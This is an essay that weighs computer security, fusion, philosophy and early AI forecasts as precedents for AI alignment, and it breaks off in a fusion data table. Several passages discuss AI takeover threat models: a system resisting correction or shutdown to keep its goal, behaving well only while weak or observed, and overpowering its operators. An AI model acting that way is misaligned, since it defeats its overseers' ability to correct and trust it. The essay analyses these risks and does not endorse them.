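# Long-failing fields as precedents for AI alignment: computer security, fusion power, philosophy and early AI

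## The argument from long failure and its four precedents

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is very capable. Nobody has yet shown how to do this for a system far more capable than its makers, and people disagree sharply about whether anyone will before such a system exists. One argument that they won't comes from the history of other fields. Able people worked for decades on computer security, fusion power, philosophy and early artificial intelligence without solving the central problem in each. A precedent, in this argument, is a case like these used to predict how alignment will go. A structural feature is the property of the problem that the person citing the precedent thinks explains the outcome, such as an opponent who fights back or the lack of any clear measure of success.

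### What the pessimists expect

*What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026) describes alignment in its everyday sense as making sure that a system follows what people mean and not merely the literal instruction. Alignment pessimists expect present efforts to fail on very capable AI in the time available. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also its thesis.

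The "it" is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including scientific and military ones. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction from the same year, divides the alignment of such a system into two problems. Outer alignment is picking the right goal, and inner alignment is getting the system to have any particular goal, even a crude one. MIRI thinks the inner problem is more basic, because a badly chosen goal matters little while developers have no way to give the system the goal they chose.

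Companies build these systems by arranging billions of numbers into a repetitive structure and running a fairly simple algorithm that adjusts them over months of training until the outputs score well. Nobody can look at the finished numbers and see what behaviour they encode, as Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book. Training rewards good behaviour, but more than one goal could produce the same behaviour. The pessimists' usual illustration is evolution, which favoured humans who left descendants but produced a species that craves ice cream and invented contraception. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test the results and change course. A system with the wrong goal would also have a reason to keep it, because being switched off or rewritten lowers the chance of achieving almost any goal. MIRI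 therefore expects a capable enough system to resist correction.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares says that building smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques would most likely kill everyone. He doesn't present this as certain. In an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), he compared the book's title to a warning that a bus is heading for a cliff. There may be a tree on the way down, but sensible people stop the bus before debating the odds. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, shares part of this worry. He wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and Singh reports that he put the chance of AI killing all humans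 within a decade at more than 10%.

The pessimists would also accept an imperfect result. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons for expecting catastrophe, Yudkowsky (2022) says he would accept a powerful AI that carries out some enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

### The argument in steps

Nothing so far depends on fusion or philosophy. The historical argument is a separate one, and it runs like this:

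1. A field worked on its central problem for decades without solving it.
2. It failed because the problem has structural feature S.
3. Alignment has S too.
4. So alignment will probably fail as well, at least in the time available.

Step 1 is a matter of record. Step 4 is a reasonable bet if the earlier steps hold and no relevant difference between the precedent and alignment changes the odds. The argument therefore depends mainly on steps 2 and 3.

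Step 2 is a causal claim about the past, and it is hard to establish because a field that fails for fifty years has many features throughout that time, any of which might explain the failure. If fusion power is late because plasma is hard to confine, it is a precedent for problems with a difficult physical obstacle. If it is late because governments never paid for the machines the early schedules assumed, it is a precedent for underfunded projects, and nothing follows about alignment unless alignment is also short of money. The first fusion power station would open on the same date in either case, so the delay alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

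A reader can accept all the claims about the past and still reject step 3. Quintin Pope does this for computer security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), arguing that AI systems in training do not face adversaries to the same extent as ordinary computer systems.

Surface similarity helps with neither step. Security engineers and alignment researchers both work on software, and philosophers and alignment researchers both argue about values, but these similarities don't explain why security and philosophy are unfinished. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* warns against inferring that two things work alike because they look alike. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that no feature is deep or shallow in itself. For example, a hammer may match a mask in colour and texture, which is trivial when asking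 how hard the hammer is to carry but important when deciding whether to hang it on the wall. Hanson's version is more useful here because the question is whether researchers will solve a problem before a deadline, so the relevant features are those that speed up or slow down a solution.

### What makes an analogy hold

Philosophers have no accepted rule for valid inference by analogy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) doubts that a simple one exists. They do have a good vocabulary for finding the weak spot in a particular case. John Maynard Keynes sorted the material into a positive analogy (features both cases share), a negative analogy (known differences) and a neutral analogy (features of the familiar case that nobody has yet checked in the new one). Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set the two cases side by side in columns. For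 computer security the columns might begin like this:

| | Computer security | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | One overlooked flaw can defeat the whole defence | The same, if the system looks for flaws |
| Different | Engineers can usually repair a system after a breach | After a bad enough failure nobody can |
| Not yet compared | Attackers adapt to each new defence | Do models adapt to training in this way? |
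| Outcome | Unfinished after decades | Also unfinished when it matters? |

Reading across the columns gives Hesse's horizontal relations, the likenesses and differences between cases, while reading down a column gives the vertical relations, which connect a feature to the outcome within a single case. Counting likenesses across the columns can lead to bad inferences, as an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to flock together, but it doesn't follow that congruent line segments gather in groups.

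An extra similarity can even weaken an argument from analogy, if the shared feature counts against the conclusion. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some support to the idea of simple life on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But the case for life is stronger for early Mars, because cold makes life less likely anywhere.

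Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally linked to the outcome in the familiar case, and that the new case not be known to lack any essential feature of the familiar one. Physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. On Hesse's account, that analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow.

The causal requirement is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and guessed that lightning, too, would be drawn to metal points. His argument was good even though he knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties to this attraction. But Franklin could test his guess by experiment, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody can safely do that with a superintelligence.

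Paul Bartha's more recent account keeps what is right in Hesse's and relaxes the rest. It sets two conditions, which roughly match steps 2 and 3. The first is a prior association, meaning a clear connection, causal or otherwise, between the shared features and the outcome in the familiar case. The second is potential for generalisation, meaning some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known critical disanalogy to block it. The order matters because nobody can tell which differences are critical until the advocate has spelled out the connection.

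The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies that raise the probability of a claim from analogies that only show it deserves investigation. *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran's review of Bartha's book, adds that analogical arguments are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people tend to use them on subjects they don't yet understand well enough for anything better, as is the case with alignment. A single precedent would have to be strong to support the "probably" in step 4, but it could be much weaker and still show that the claim should be taken seriously.

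### Four meanings of failure

The four fields didn't all fail in the same sense, so four precedents aren't necessarily better than one, even though standard advice holds that several analogies supporting the same conclusion are stronger than a single analogy.

Engineers regularly fix individual flaws in computer security, but the problem persists because attackers look for the ones they missed. This precedent applies to alignment only if something plays the attacker's role there. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares assign that role to the superintelligence itself.

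Fusion researchers have no opponent, and physicists agree on what a working power station is and can measure how close they are to one. The schedule failed, because the expected finish date moved further away as the work went on. An alignment researcher who takes fusion as a guide should expect measurable progress and a late delivery. Whether that delay is harmless or fatal depends entirely on whether there is a deadline.

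Philosophers often cannot agree on what would count as a solution. Yudkowsky makes much the same criticism of alignment research in *AGI Ruin*, where he writes that the field would not be able to recognise real progress if it occurred, and that a billion dollars of new funding would produce mostly noise.

The founders of AI greatly underestimated how hard their problems were. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop hoped for a significant advance in a single summer, but it took decades for machines to do much of what the founders had in mind. Since machines now do much of it, early AI is evidence that people at the start of a field can be overconfident, and rather poor evidence that a problem will never be solved.

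Each of these four arguments has its own S, so one can fail without the others failing. Showing that models in training behave nothing like attackers, for example, would answer the argument from security but not the one from philosophy. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) uses other precedents. It measures difficulty in person-years of effort and finds alignment harder than the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme. Its rough guess is that 10–20% of the work is done, and even on this milder view the work is not on track to finish in time.

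### A century and unlimited retries

Yudkowsky's own claim is narrower than the historical argument. In the preamble to *AGI Ruin* he denies that anything on his list is impossible. Given a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He gives an example from machine learning, where most neural networks once used the sigmoid, a fragile function that passes the training signal badly through many layers. The field took decades to find and adopt the ReLU, which works much better and is simply max(x, 0), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and returns zero otherwise. Alignment may have answers as simple as that, and Yudkowsky expects that people would find them "if we had 100 years to solve it using unlimited retries".

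He thinks they are off course for the first critical try, the first time anyone runs a system able to cause irreversible catastrophe, after which nobody can correct a mistake. Researchers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but not from an error that kills them. He adds a time limit because chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He estimates that five other groups will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. He regards either constraint alone as a terrible challenge by historical standards.

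This fits the four precedents unevenly. Philosophers have had well over a century and as many retries as they wanted. If alignment were like philosophy in every respect, Yudkowsky's hundred years would not be enough, so he can cite philosophy as a precedent for the difficulty of recognising progress, but not for the full length of time its problems have gone unsolved. Fusion suits him better, since several decades of unfinished work is compatible with success inside a century. All four fields were also free to fail and start again. This difference from alignment is a reason for more worry, because their records show how long hard problems take when mistakes are survivable.

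People disagree about how sharp the critical moment will be. Kraus sees no good reason to expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs strong enough to be a point of no return. Without such a break, developers could keep adapting their methods a step at a time. A commenter under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares this to a machine built in America, which usually still works when its owner takes it to Australia. The comparison seems right, within limits. Higher stakes don't by themselves make a system behave differently, so pessimists need to explain why they would. Yudkowsky's explanation is that a system has some options, such as overpowering its operators, only once it is strong enough, so tests on weaker systems can at best imitate the choice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects trouble at about the same point. Transformer's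 *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him on how radically a system's possible actions expand once it becomes more powerful than humans. He puts the chance of things going really badly at 25%.

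## Forecast records: the early promises of artificial intelligence

Early AI is the usual precedent for overconfidence in a new field. Yudkowsky draws on it in item 37 of *AGI Ruin*, which first describes an ordinary scientific career. A young scientist takes on a problem that looks manageable and ignores older colleagues who warn that it is harder than it looks. After enough failed theories or broken machines, the scientist becomes one of the older people giving warnings. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop had no such veterans to warn them, because the field was just starting, and their excessive optimism killed nobody.

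Yudkowsky thinks alignment researchers are in the same position, but that the consequences of error are far worse. If the first major failure kills everyone, the field will never have veterans who learned from it. He therefore advises anyone who can foresee that experience will make them more pessimistic to be more pessimistic now. This follows from a standard result in probability, that a person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, a builder who knows that a certain type of house usually takes four years to build should promise it in four years rather than one.

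The advice only works for someone who knows in advance which direction the error will be in. Early AI is useful here because several of its founders published forecasts for specific dates that have since passed.

### Alchemists and armies

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares extended the charge from individual optimists to the whole field. Chapter 11 of their book is titled *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, and they explain the comparison in an online supplement, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* AI companies have put forward perhaps half a dozen plans for surviving superintelligence, but they argue that this doesn't mean any of the plans has a chance. Alchemists in the year 1100 could also have offered half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, and none would have worked. Both goals are possible in principle, they say, since people who understand atomic physics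 can now turn tiny amounts of lead into gold.

The argument is about how much extra plans improve the odds of success. Suppose each of six plans has a 20% chance of working. If the chances are independent, at least one plan works 74% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). If all six depend on the same missing piece of knowledge, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one works is still 20%.

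They also argue that measurement doesn't make up for a field's immaturity, and give the example of OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fibre submersible. It fitted the hull with sensors meant to warn of a failure. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency. A few more dives went well, but in June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard.

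AI is a counterexample to the claim that people in an immature field have no chance of success. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that nobody has a mature theory of intelligence, yet companies have built very capable systems without one by trying many things and keeping what worked. The alchemists' plans were bound to fail, however many they tried, because no chemical reaction turns one element into another. Nobody has shown that training an AI has a limit of that kind. But people in an immature field do have to learn by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this for submarines, since early ones often flooded or exploded and engineers learned from the wrecks. The alchemy comparison is therefore mostly another way of stating the problem of the first critical try.

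Training an army not to stage a coup may be a closer comparison. Governments can test their soldiers, and the tests give moderately good evidence that soldiers will usually obey civilians. The reasons they sometimes don't are fairly well understood. It is uncertain whether obedience in ordinary service generalises to a moment when the generals could seize power. If alignment is like this, researchers have informative tests and one very hard open question, which is a much better position than the alchemists'.

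A pessimist can object that the comparison assumes what it needs to show, because making soldiers obey in the right way, including by refusing illegal orders, already requires a general solution to controlling intelligent agents. That seems to demand too much. A government needs only enough influence over its soldiers to keep them out of power, not the ability to give them any values it likes, and many governments have had that influence for generations. The better objection is that an AI's good behaviour has to generalise from conditions where failure is survivable to conditions where it isn't. Yudkowsky warns in *AGI Ruin* that a problem developers have patched in a weaker system may come back in a stronger one. A general can also learn a lot about soldiers from history and self-knowledge because they are human, whereas an AI developer can rely on neither to the same degree.

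### What the founders put in writing

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) is more careful than its reputation suggests. McCarthy and his colleagues proposed a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their topics included language, networks of artificial neurons, abstraction, creativity and self-improvement. They promised a significant advance on "one or more of these problems", but did not promise to build a thinking machine by the end of the summer.

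Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh examined this text in *AI prediction case study 1* (2013). They tried to judge the plan only on what its organisers knew at the time, and found it fairly reasonable. Some of the organisers had built working computers or programming languages, and they were used to making simple models of complicated problems and then improving them. Computers could already do mathematics that had previously required skilled people. Nobody yet knew of Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning takes machines little computing power, while the perception and movement that come easily to a toddler take an enormous amount. So the organisers had no strong reason to think that parsing English would be harder than calculation.

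There were grounds for doubt even then. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the day, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected AI soon had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. Armstrong and his colleagues conclude that the proposal mainly needed more humility about which parts would prove hard. *In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype*, a forum post on the same document, goes further, arguing that a rational reader in 1955 would have thought AI was probably imminent. A commenter there disagrees, because statisticians had spent two centuries learning from data and knew how difficult it was. This is a fair correction to item 37. The Dartmouth group had no one with long experience of the problem, but a neighboring field did. People who cite computer security or fusion to alignment researchers are trying to supply the same kind of outside experience.

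The bolder promises came later. In November 1957, Herbert Simon, who would win a Nobel prize in economics, spoke at an operations research banquet in Pittsburgh. Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell published the address, their joint work, as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). It contains four predictions for the next ten years, all reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957: When machines that think, learn, and create arrived* (2020). Two appear below, along with forecasts by Herbert Gelernter, who built a program that proved geometry theorems; the mathematician and codebreaker I. J. Good; and Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers.

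| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | Decades late |
| Machines will prove interesting theorems in number theory (Gelernter) | 1960 | 1963 | Missed |
| Machines will set off an explosion in science (Good) | 1962 | 1978 | Missed |
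| The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" (Minsky) | 1967 | Within a generation | Missed |
| An ultraintelligent machine, far better than any human at every intellectual activity (Good) | 1970 | 1984–2004 | Missed |

In 1962, Good expected the breakthrough in 1978, and by 1970 he expected it around 1994. His predicted date had slipped by about sixteen years in eight years.

Simon and Newell's other two predictions are harder to judge. They thought critics would find considerable aesthetic value in music written by a computer, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements" about them. Both could be counted as correct on a generous reading, which Simon seems to have favored. In an email exchange between Rapaport and Simon (1998), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote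 that he would make them again for the same reasons, although the chess prediction had taken forty years to come true instead of ten. Forecasters therefore don't always change their minds after a public failure, even if they live to see it.

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) found that two of the most quoted forecasts of the period are weaker evidence than they look. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face, so he may not have meant a machine with general human intelligence. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years.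 Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, and the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him Ronald.

### The warnings they had

Within a year of the banquet speech, Richard Bellman, a leading applied mathematician, wrote a sarcastic *Letter to the Editor* proposing a "Principle of Optimism", under which would-be prophets should never make negative predictions. In their reply (1958), also a *Letter to the Editor*, Simon and Newell wrote that he had accused them of being incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

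Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was one of the four signatories of the Dartmouth proposal. In 1961, Muehlhauser reports, he told a panel that attempts to simulate thought had met with only qualified success, and that pattern recognition or translation might need a different type of computer. At the same event, John Pierce of Bell Labs opened by admitting that he was no expert on computers. John McCarthy, another signatory, told him that his picture of computing was almost completely false because it was static. Minsky offered to bet on what machines would eventually do, and Pierce asked how long he would have to wait to collect.

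The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most detailed early critique, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He looked at game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that each had a dramatic early success and then ran into unexpected difficulties. In chess, a program written at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a reduced board in 1956. Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw announced a more elaborate program in 1958, and a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in October 1960. The main improvement Dreyfus could find by 1965 was that computers could play on a full-sized board, though they played badly.

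A leading cyberneticist praised Gelernter's theorem prover for a proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for two thousand years. The proof showed that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who wrote in about AD 300. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who surveyed that work, thought early progress had misled people because the many problems they solved first were the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard.

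Dreyfus thought the trouble had a common source. People tolerate ambiguity, separate the essential from the incidental, and use things at the edge of their attention. He argued that nobody could break these abilities down into steps for a digital computer. He thought progress on the harder tasks would require an entirely different sort of machine, for which the only prototype was the brain.

AI researchers were unimpressed. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" that addresses Dreyfus's charges against Simon. Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers but concluded that Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus's conclusion about digital computers is false if taken literally, since today's AI runs on them, but Muehlhauser points out that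 he often used "digital computer" to mean one programmed with explicit symbols and rules, in the style of the time. On that reading Dreyfus was close to the truth, and Shannon was closer still. Shannon had imagined a machine, roughly like a neural network, in which no single component did anything simple or easy to describe and groups of components did the work together.

The British government asked Lighthill for its own assessment. His *Artificial Intelligence* (1973) described how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading and discussion. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* pointed out that Lighthill was a famous hydrodynamicist with no previous acquaintance with AI. Lighthill sorted the work into three categories: A for automation, C for computer models of the nervous system, and B for the attempt to bridge the two, largely by building robots. According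 to an encyclopedia entry on the *Lighthill report*, he judged category B a failure. General methods broke down in a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows so fast with the size of a problem that no computer can search them. Britain then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

Lighthill also expected that within 25 years, by 1998, category A would become ordinary engineering, C would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon B. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov by then, and general-purpose AI, the ambition behind category B, is now the main business of several very large companies. The sceptics of early AI judged the methods of their time well but were considerably worse at predicting where the field would end up.

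### How typical the optimists were

A few famous quotations can't show what a whole field believed, so in 2012 Armstrong and Sotala analysed a large collection of dated predictions. They found that over a third of the forecasters expected AI to arrive 15 to 25 years after they made their predictions. Forecasters seem to have habitually chosen dates near enough to be exciting but far enough away to be safe.

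Muehlhauser examined a later version of the collection, with 65 forecasts, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from it. Only 5 of the forecasts come from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 come from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 come from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with MIRI assembled the original collection, and Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, belonged to the futurist group, so collectors with other contacts might have found different forecasts.

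Muehlhauser also read several histories of the field and traced many of the best-known predictions to their original sources. He concluded that some of the earliest researchers, but not all, thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. Most early papers give no timetable, and he suspects that the doubters had less reason to write one down. The earliest survey he found dates from 1972 and covers 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. When asked how long it would take for computers to show adult human intelligence, 27% said less than 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The last group was right, since no such system existed by 2022. But by 1972 the first disappointments had already made many people more cautious, so the survey doesn't show what the same scientists would have answered in 1957.

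His most useful estimate is of what he himself would have believed in the 1950s or 1960s. After less than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to Simon and Minsky, he thinks he could easily have shared their optimism, but after more than 40 hours and a serious attempt to forecast the pace of progress, he would probably have ended up nearer to Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he made this guess knowing how things turned out. Still, it supports part of item 37. If a careful outsider could have reached the veterans' view without waiting for the failures, alignment researchers can try to do the same.

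The field eventually acquired veterans, and they behaved much as Yudkowsky describes. In the early 1980s companies began to make money from expert systems, programs that applied a human specialist's rules to a narrow task, and investment rose quickly. In 1984, 28 years after the Dartmouth workshop, senior researchers held a panel to remind younger colleagues of the earlier promises, and introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared.

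### Late, then early

In their 2013 case study, Armstrong and his co-authors wrote that nobody had yet completed any of the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal. Thirteen years later, machines hold conversations in ordinary language and solve many problems that only people could solve before. The founders correctly predicted that machines could do these things, but expected them half a century or more too early.

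More recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of results. He finds that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but assuming that their six-month promises would take six to 18 months would have worked well.

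Some of the misses were large. In 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most of his fellow panelists, but models reached 94% by September. In December 2024 more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, but by Todd's account AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026.

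Todd's sample is short and leans towards benchmarks, and he notes that forecasters were right to expect little effect so far on employment or GDP. Other assessments are milder. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly close to the result. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The clearest miss was on a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

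Longer forecasts have been less accurate. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and when developers could afford it, and predicted its arrival in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges most of the report's assumptions sound but its date about twenty years too late. A forecaster who had learned from Simon to distrust short timelines would have made much the same error. Yudkowsky's advice to update in advance requires knowing which way to adjust a forecast, but the record as a whole better supports wide error bars than a correction in one direction.

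### What a late success is worth

Early AI is limited evidence that founders misjudge how long the work will take. It is a single case, and people remember it because the forecasts were so wrong. A commenter under *AI prediction case study 1* suggests treating the Dartmouth proposal as a project estimate, since it specified a goal, a staff and a schedule. Its reference class, the set of past cases from which to take a base rate, would then be ambitious scientific projects. That class includes Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme of the 1980s, which failed, and the Manhattan Project, which succeeded.

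The way AI succeeded offers alignment researchers some encouragement. The Dartmouth organisers expected to describe intelligence precisely and then program the description. Nobody ever produced such a description for language, but networks learned to use language when developers trained them on huge amounts of text. Perhaps training can also teach networks what people want without anyone having to write it down. Pessimists reply that a network can learn what people want without having that as its goal, which is the problem of inner alignment.

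Early AI and alignment differ most in how easily researchers can see failure. Early AI was about capability, where failure is usually easy to see. A program that loses to a ten-year-old is bad at chess, and a reader can tell when a translation makes no sense. This feedback didn't stop Simon from making further promises, but over the years it forced the field to drop methods that didn't work. Alignment researchers get similar feedback when a model misbehaves openly. They get much less when it behaves well, because a system that behaves well only while it is weak or under observation would look the same in a test as an aligned one. If early AI needed decades to find methods that worked, even with clear feedback, alignment could need longer.

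The chess champion came thirty years late and Minsky's deadline of one generation passed, but neither delay did lasting harm. Alignment pessimists think a late solution to their problem would not help, because it has to exist before the first critical try. If researchers expected to need five years and were wrong by the same factor as Simon was about chess, they would need twenty. Meanwhile, Todd's results suggest that the systems they have to align are arriving sooner than most people expected. Founders' optimism about hard problems and forecasters' caution about capabilities are errors in opposite directions, but both make it more likely that an alignment solution will come too late.

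Faster progress could also help if capable AI systems did much of the alignment research themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this hope as a typical symptom of an immature field, but that judgment is too hasty given how far AI has exceeded expectations in mathematics. However, mathematics is also the easiest field to check, since a computer can verify every step of a proof. Nobody yet has a comparable way to check whether a system is aligned.

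## Measured performance: fusion research since the 1950s

Few writers have argued from fusion power to alignment, although fusion's reputation for always being a few decades away makes it an obvious comparison for anyone who expects alignment to arrive late. In 2015 the computer scientist Stuart Russell wanted AI students to think about human values the way fusion researchers think about containment (Sophos News, 2015). Containing the fuel is most of the work of building a fusion machine, so Russell meant that human values belong at the centre of AI research. He did not forecast how long that research would take. The scale of difficulty in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* does not include fusion. It runs from the steam engine through Apollo to P versus NP, a famous question in theoretical computer science.

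Writers who cite fusion's delays tend to compare them with the difficulty of building AI. One forum poster argued that general AI was no closer than commercial fusion, because physicists know the laws that govern fusion and nobody has comparable laws for intelligence. The blog essay *Nuclear Fusion, "AI," and Big Science* also puts true AI further off than fusion power. Recent AI progress makes both judgments look doubtful. A reply to the forum post is more relevant to alignment, because it distinguishes fusion, which hydrogen bombs have achieved since the 1950s, from controlled fusion, which is hard. The commenter thought general AI would resemble the bomb. Aligned AI would then resemble the reactor, but that last step is a reconstruction, not an argument made by any named pessimist.

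### What the fuel has to do

The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei collide fast enough, they merge and produce a helium nucleus and a neutron. The neutron escapes with about 80% of the energy. The helium nucleus is electrically charged, so a magnetic field or dense fuel can hold it in place, and it heats the fuel around it. At the temperatures fusion requires, the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. A plasma loses heat by radiating X-rays and by conduction to its surroundings.

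In 1955 John Lawson, who worked for Britain's atomic energy programme, asked when the heating could keep up with the losses. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, retrace Lawson's reasoning and add conduction, which he had left out. Let n be the density of the plasma, T its temperature and τ its energy confinement time, meaning the time it takes to lose by conduction as much energy as it contains. In each cubic metre the plasma then ignites, or heats itself without outside help, when

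¼n²⟨σv⟩ε = Cn²√T + 3nT/τ

The left side is the heating from helium nuclei, where ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the fuel reacts at a given temperature and ε is the energy each helium nucleus carries. On the right are the losses to radiation (C is a constant) and to conduction. Dividing by n, rearranging and multiplying by T gives

nTτ = 3T² / (¼⟨σv⟩ε − C√T)

The left side is now the triple product, and the right side depends only on temperature. The right side is lowest at 14 kiloelectronvolts (keV), or roughly 160 million degrees Celsius, where it is about 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. Below 4.3 keV the plasma radiates more heat than the helium supplies, so it can't ignite however dense or well insulated it is. The usual name for these conditions on temperature and on n times τ is the "Lawson criterion".

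Density and confinement time can substitute for each other, so two very different kinds of fusion machine exist. In 1997 the Joint European Torus (JET) in England used magnets to hold a thin plasma with a confinement time of half a second. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses lasers to crush a tiny capsule of fuel. In one NIF shot, the plasma was roughly half a trillion times denser than JET's and stayed together for less than a tenth of a billionth of a second.

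### Two answers from the same shot

Gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put in. It means little until someone says what counts as "put in". Scientific gain counts the energy that reaches the plasma or the target. On 5 December 2022 NIF's lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) to a target, which released 3.15 MJ, according to OKDiario's *California fires the world's largest energy laser at a target*. The scientific gain was

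Q = 3.15 / 2.05 ≈ 1.54

This was the first time a controlled fusion experiment had passed 1. But the lasers drew far more energy than they delivered, around a hundred times more by the rough figure in *Nuclear Fusion, "AI," and Big Science*. Counting about 205 MJ of electricity as the input gives the wall-plug gain:

Q = 3.15 / 205 ≈ 0.015

A 54% surplus becomes a loss of more than 98%. A steam plant would turn only about 40% of the heat that came out back into electricity.

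Wurzel and Hsu estimate that in a practical power station, scientific gain multiplied by the efficiency of the heating equipment must be at least 10. That requires a gain of about 20 for magnetic machines and about 100 for laser machines, assuming lasers about ten times as efficient as NIF's. They reserve the name "Kitty Hawk moment", after the Wright brothers' first flight, for when a machine reaches a wall-plug gain of 1, which none has done yet.

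### Fast progress, then a long pause

Wurzel and Hsu (2025) update their collection of published results in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. The table gives some of the magnetic results and the paper's projections for two machines that had not yet run. Most of the machines are tokamaks, a type of doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber that Soviet physicists developed.

| Year | Machine | Triple product (m⁻³ keV s) |
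|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1976 | PLT | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1991 | JET | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 2021 | JET | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 2023 | JET | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
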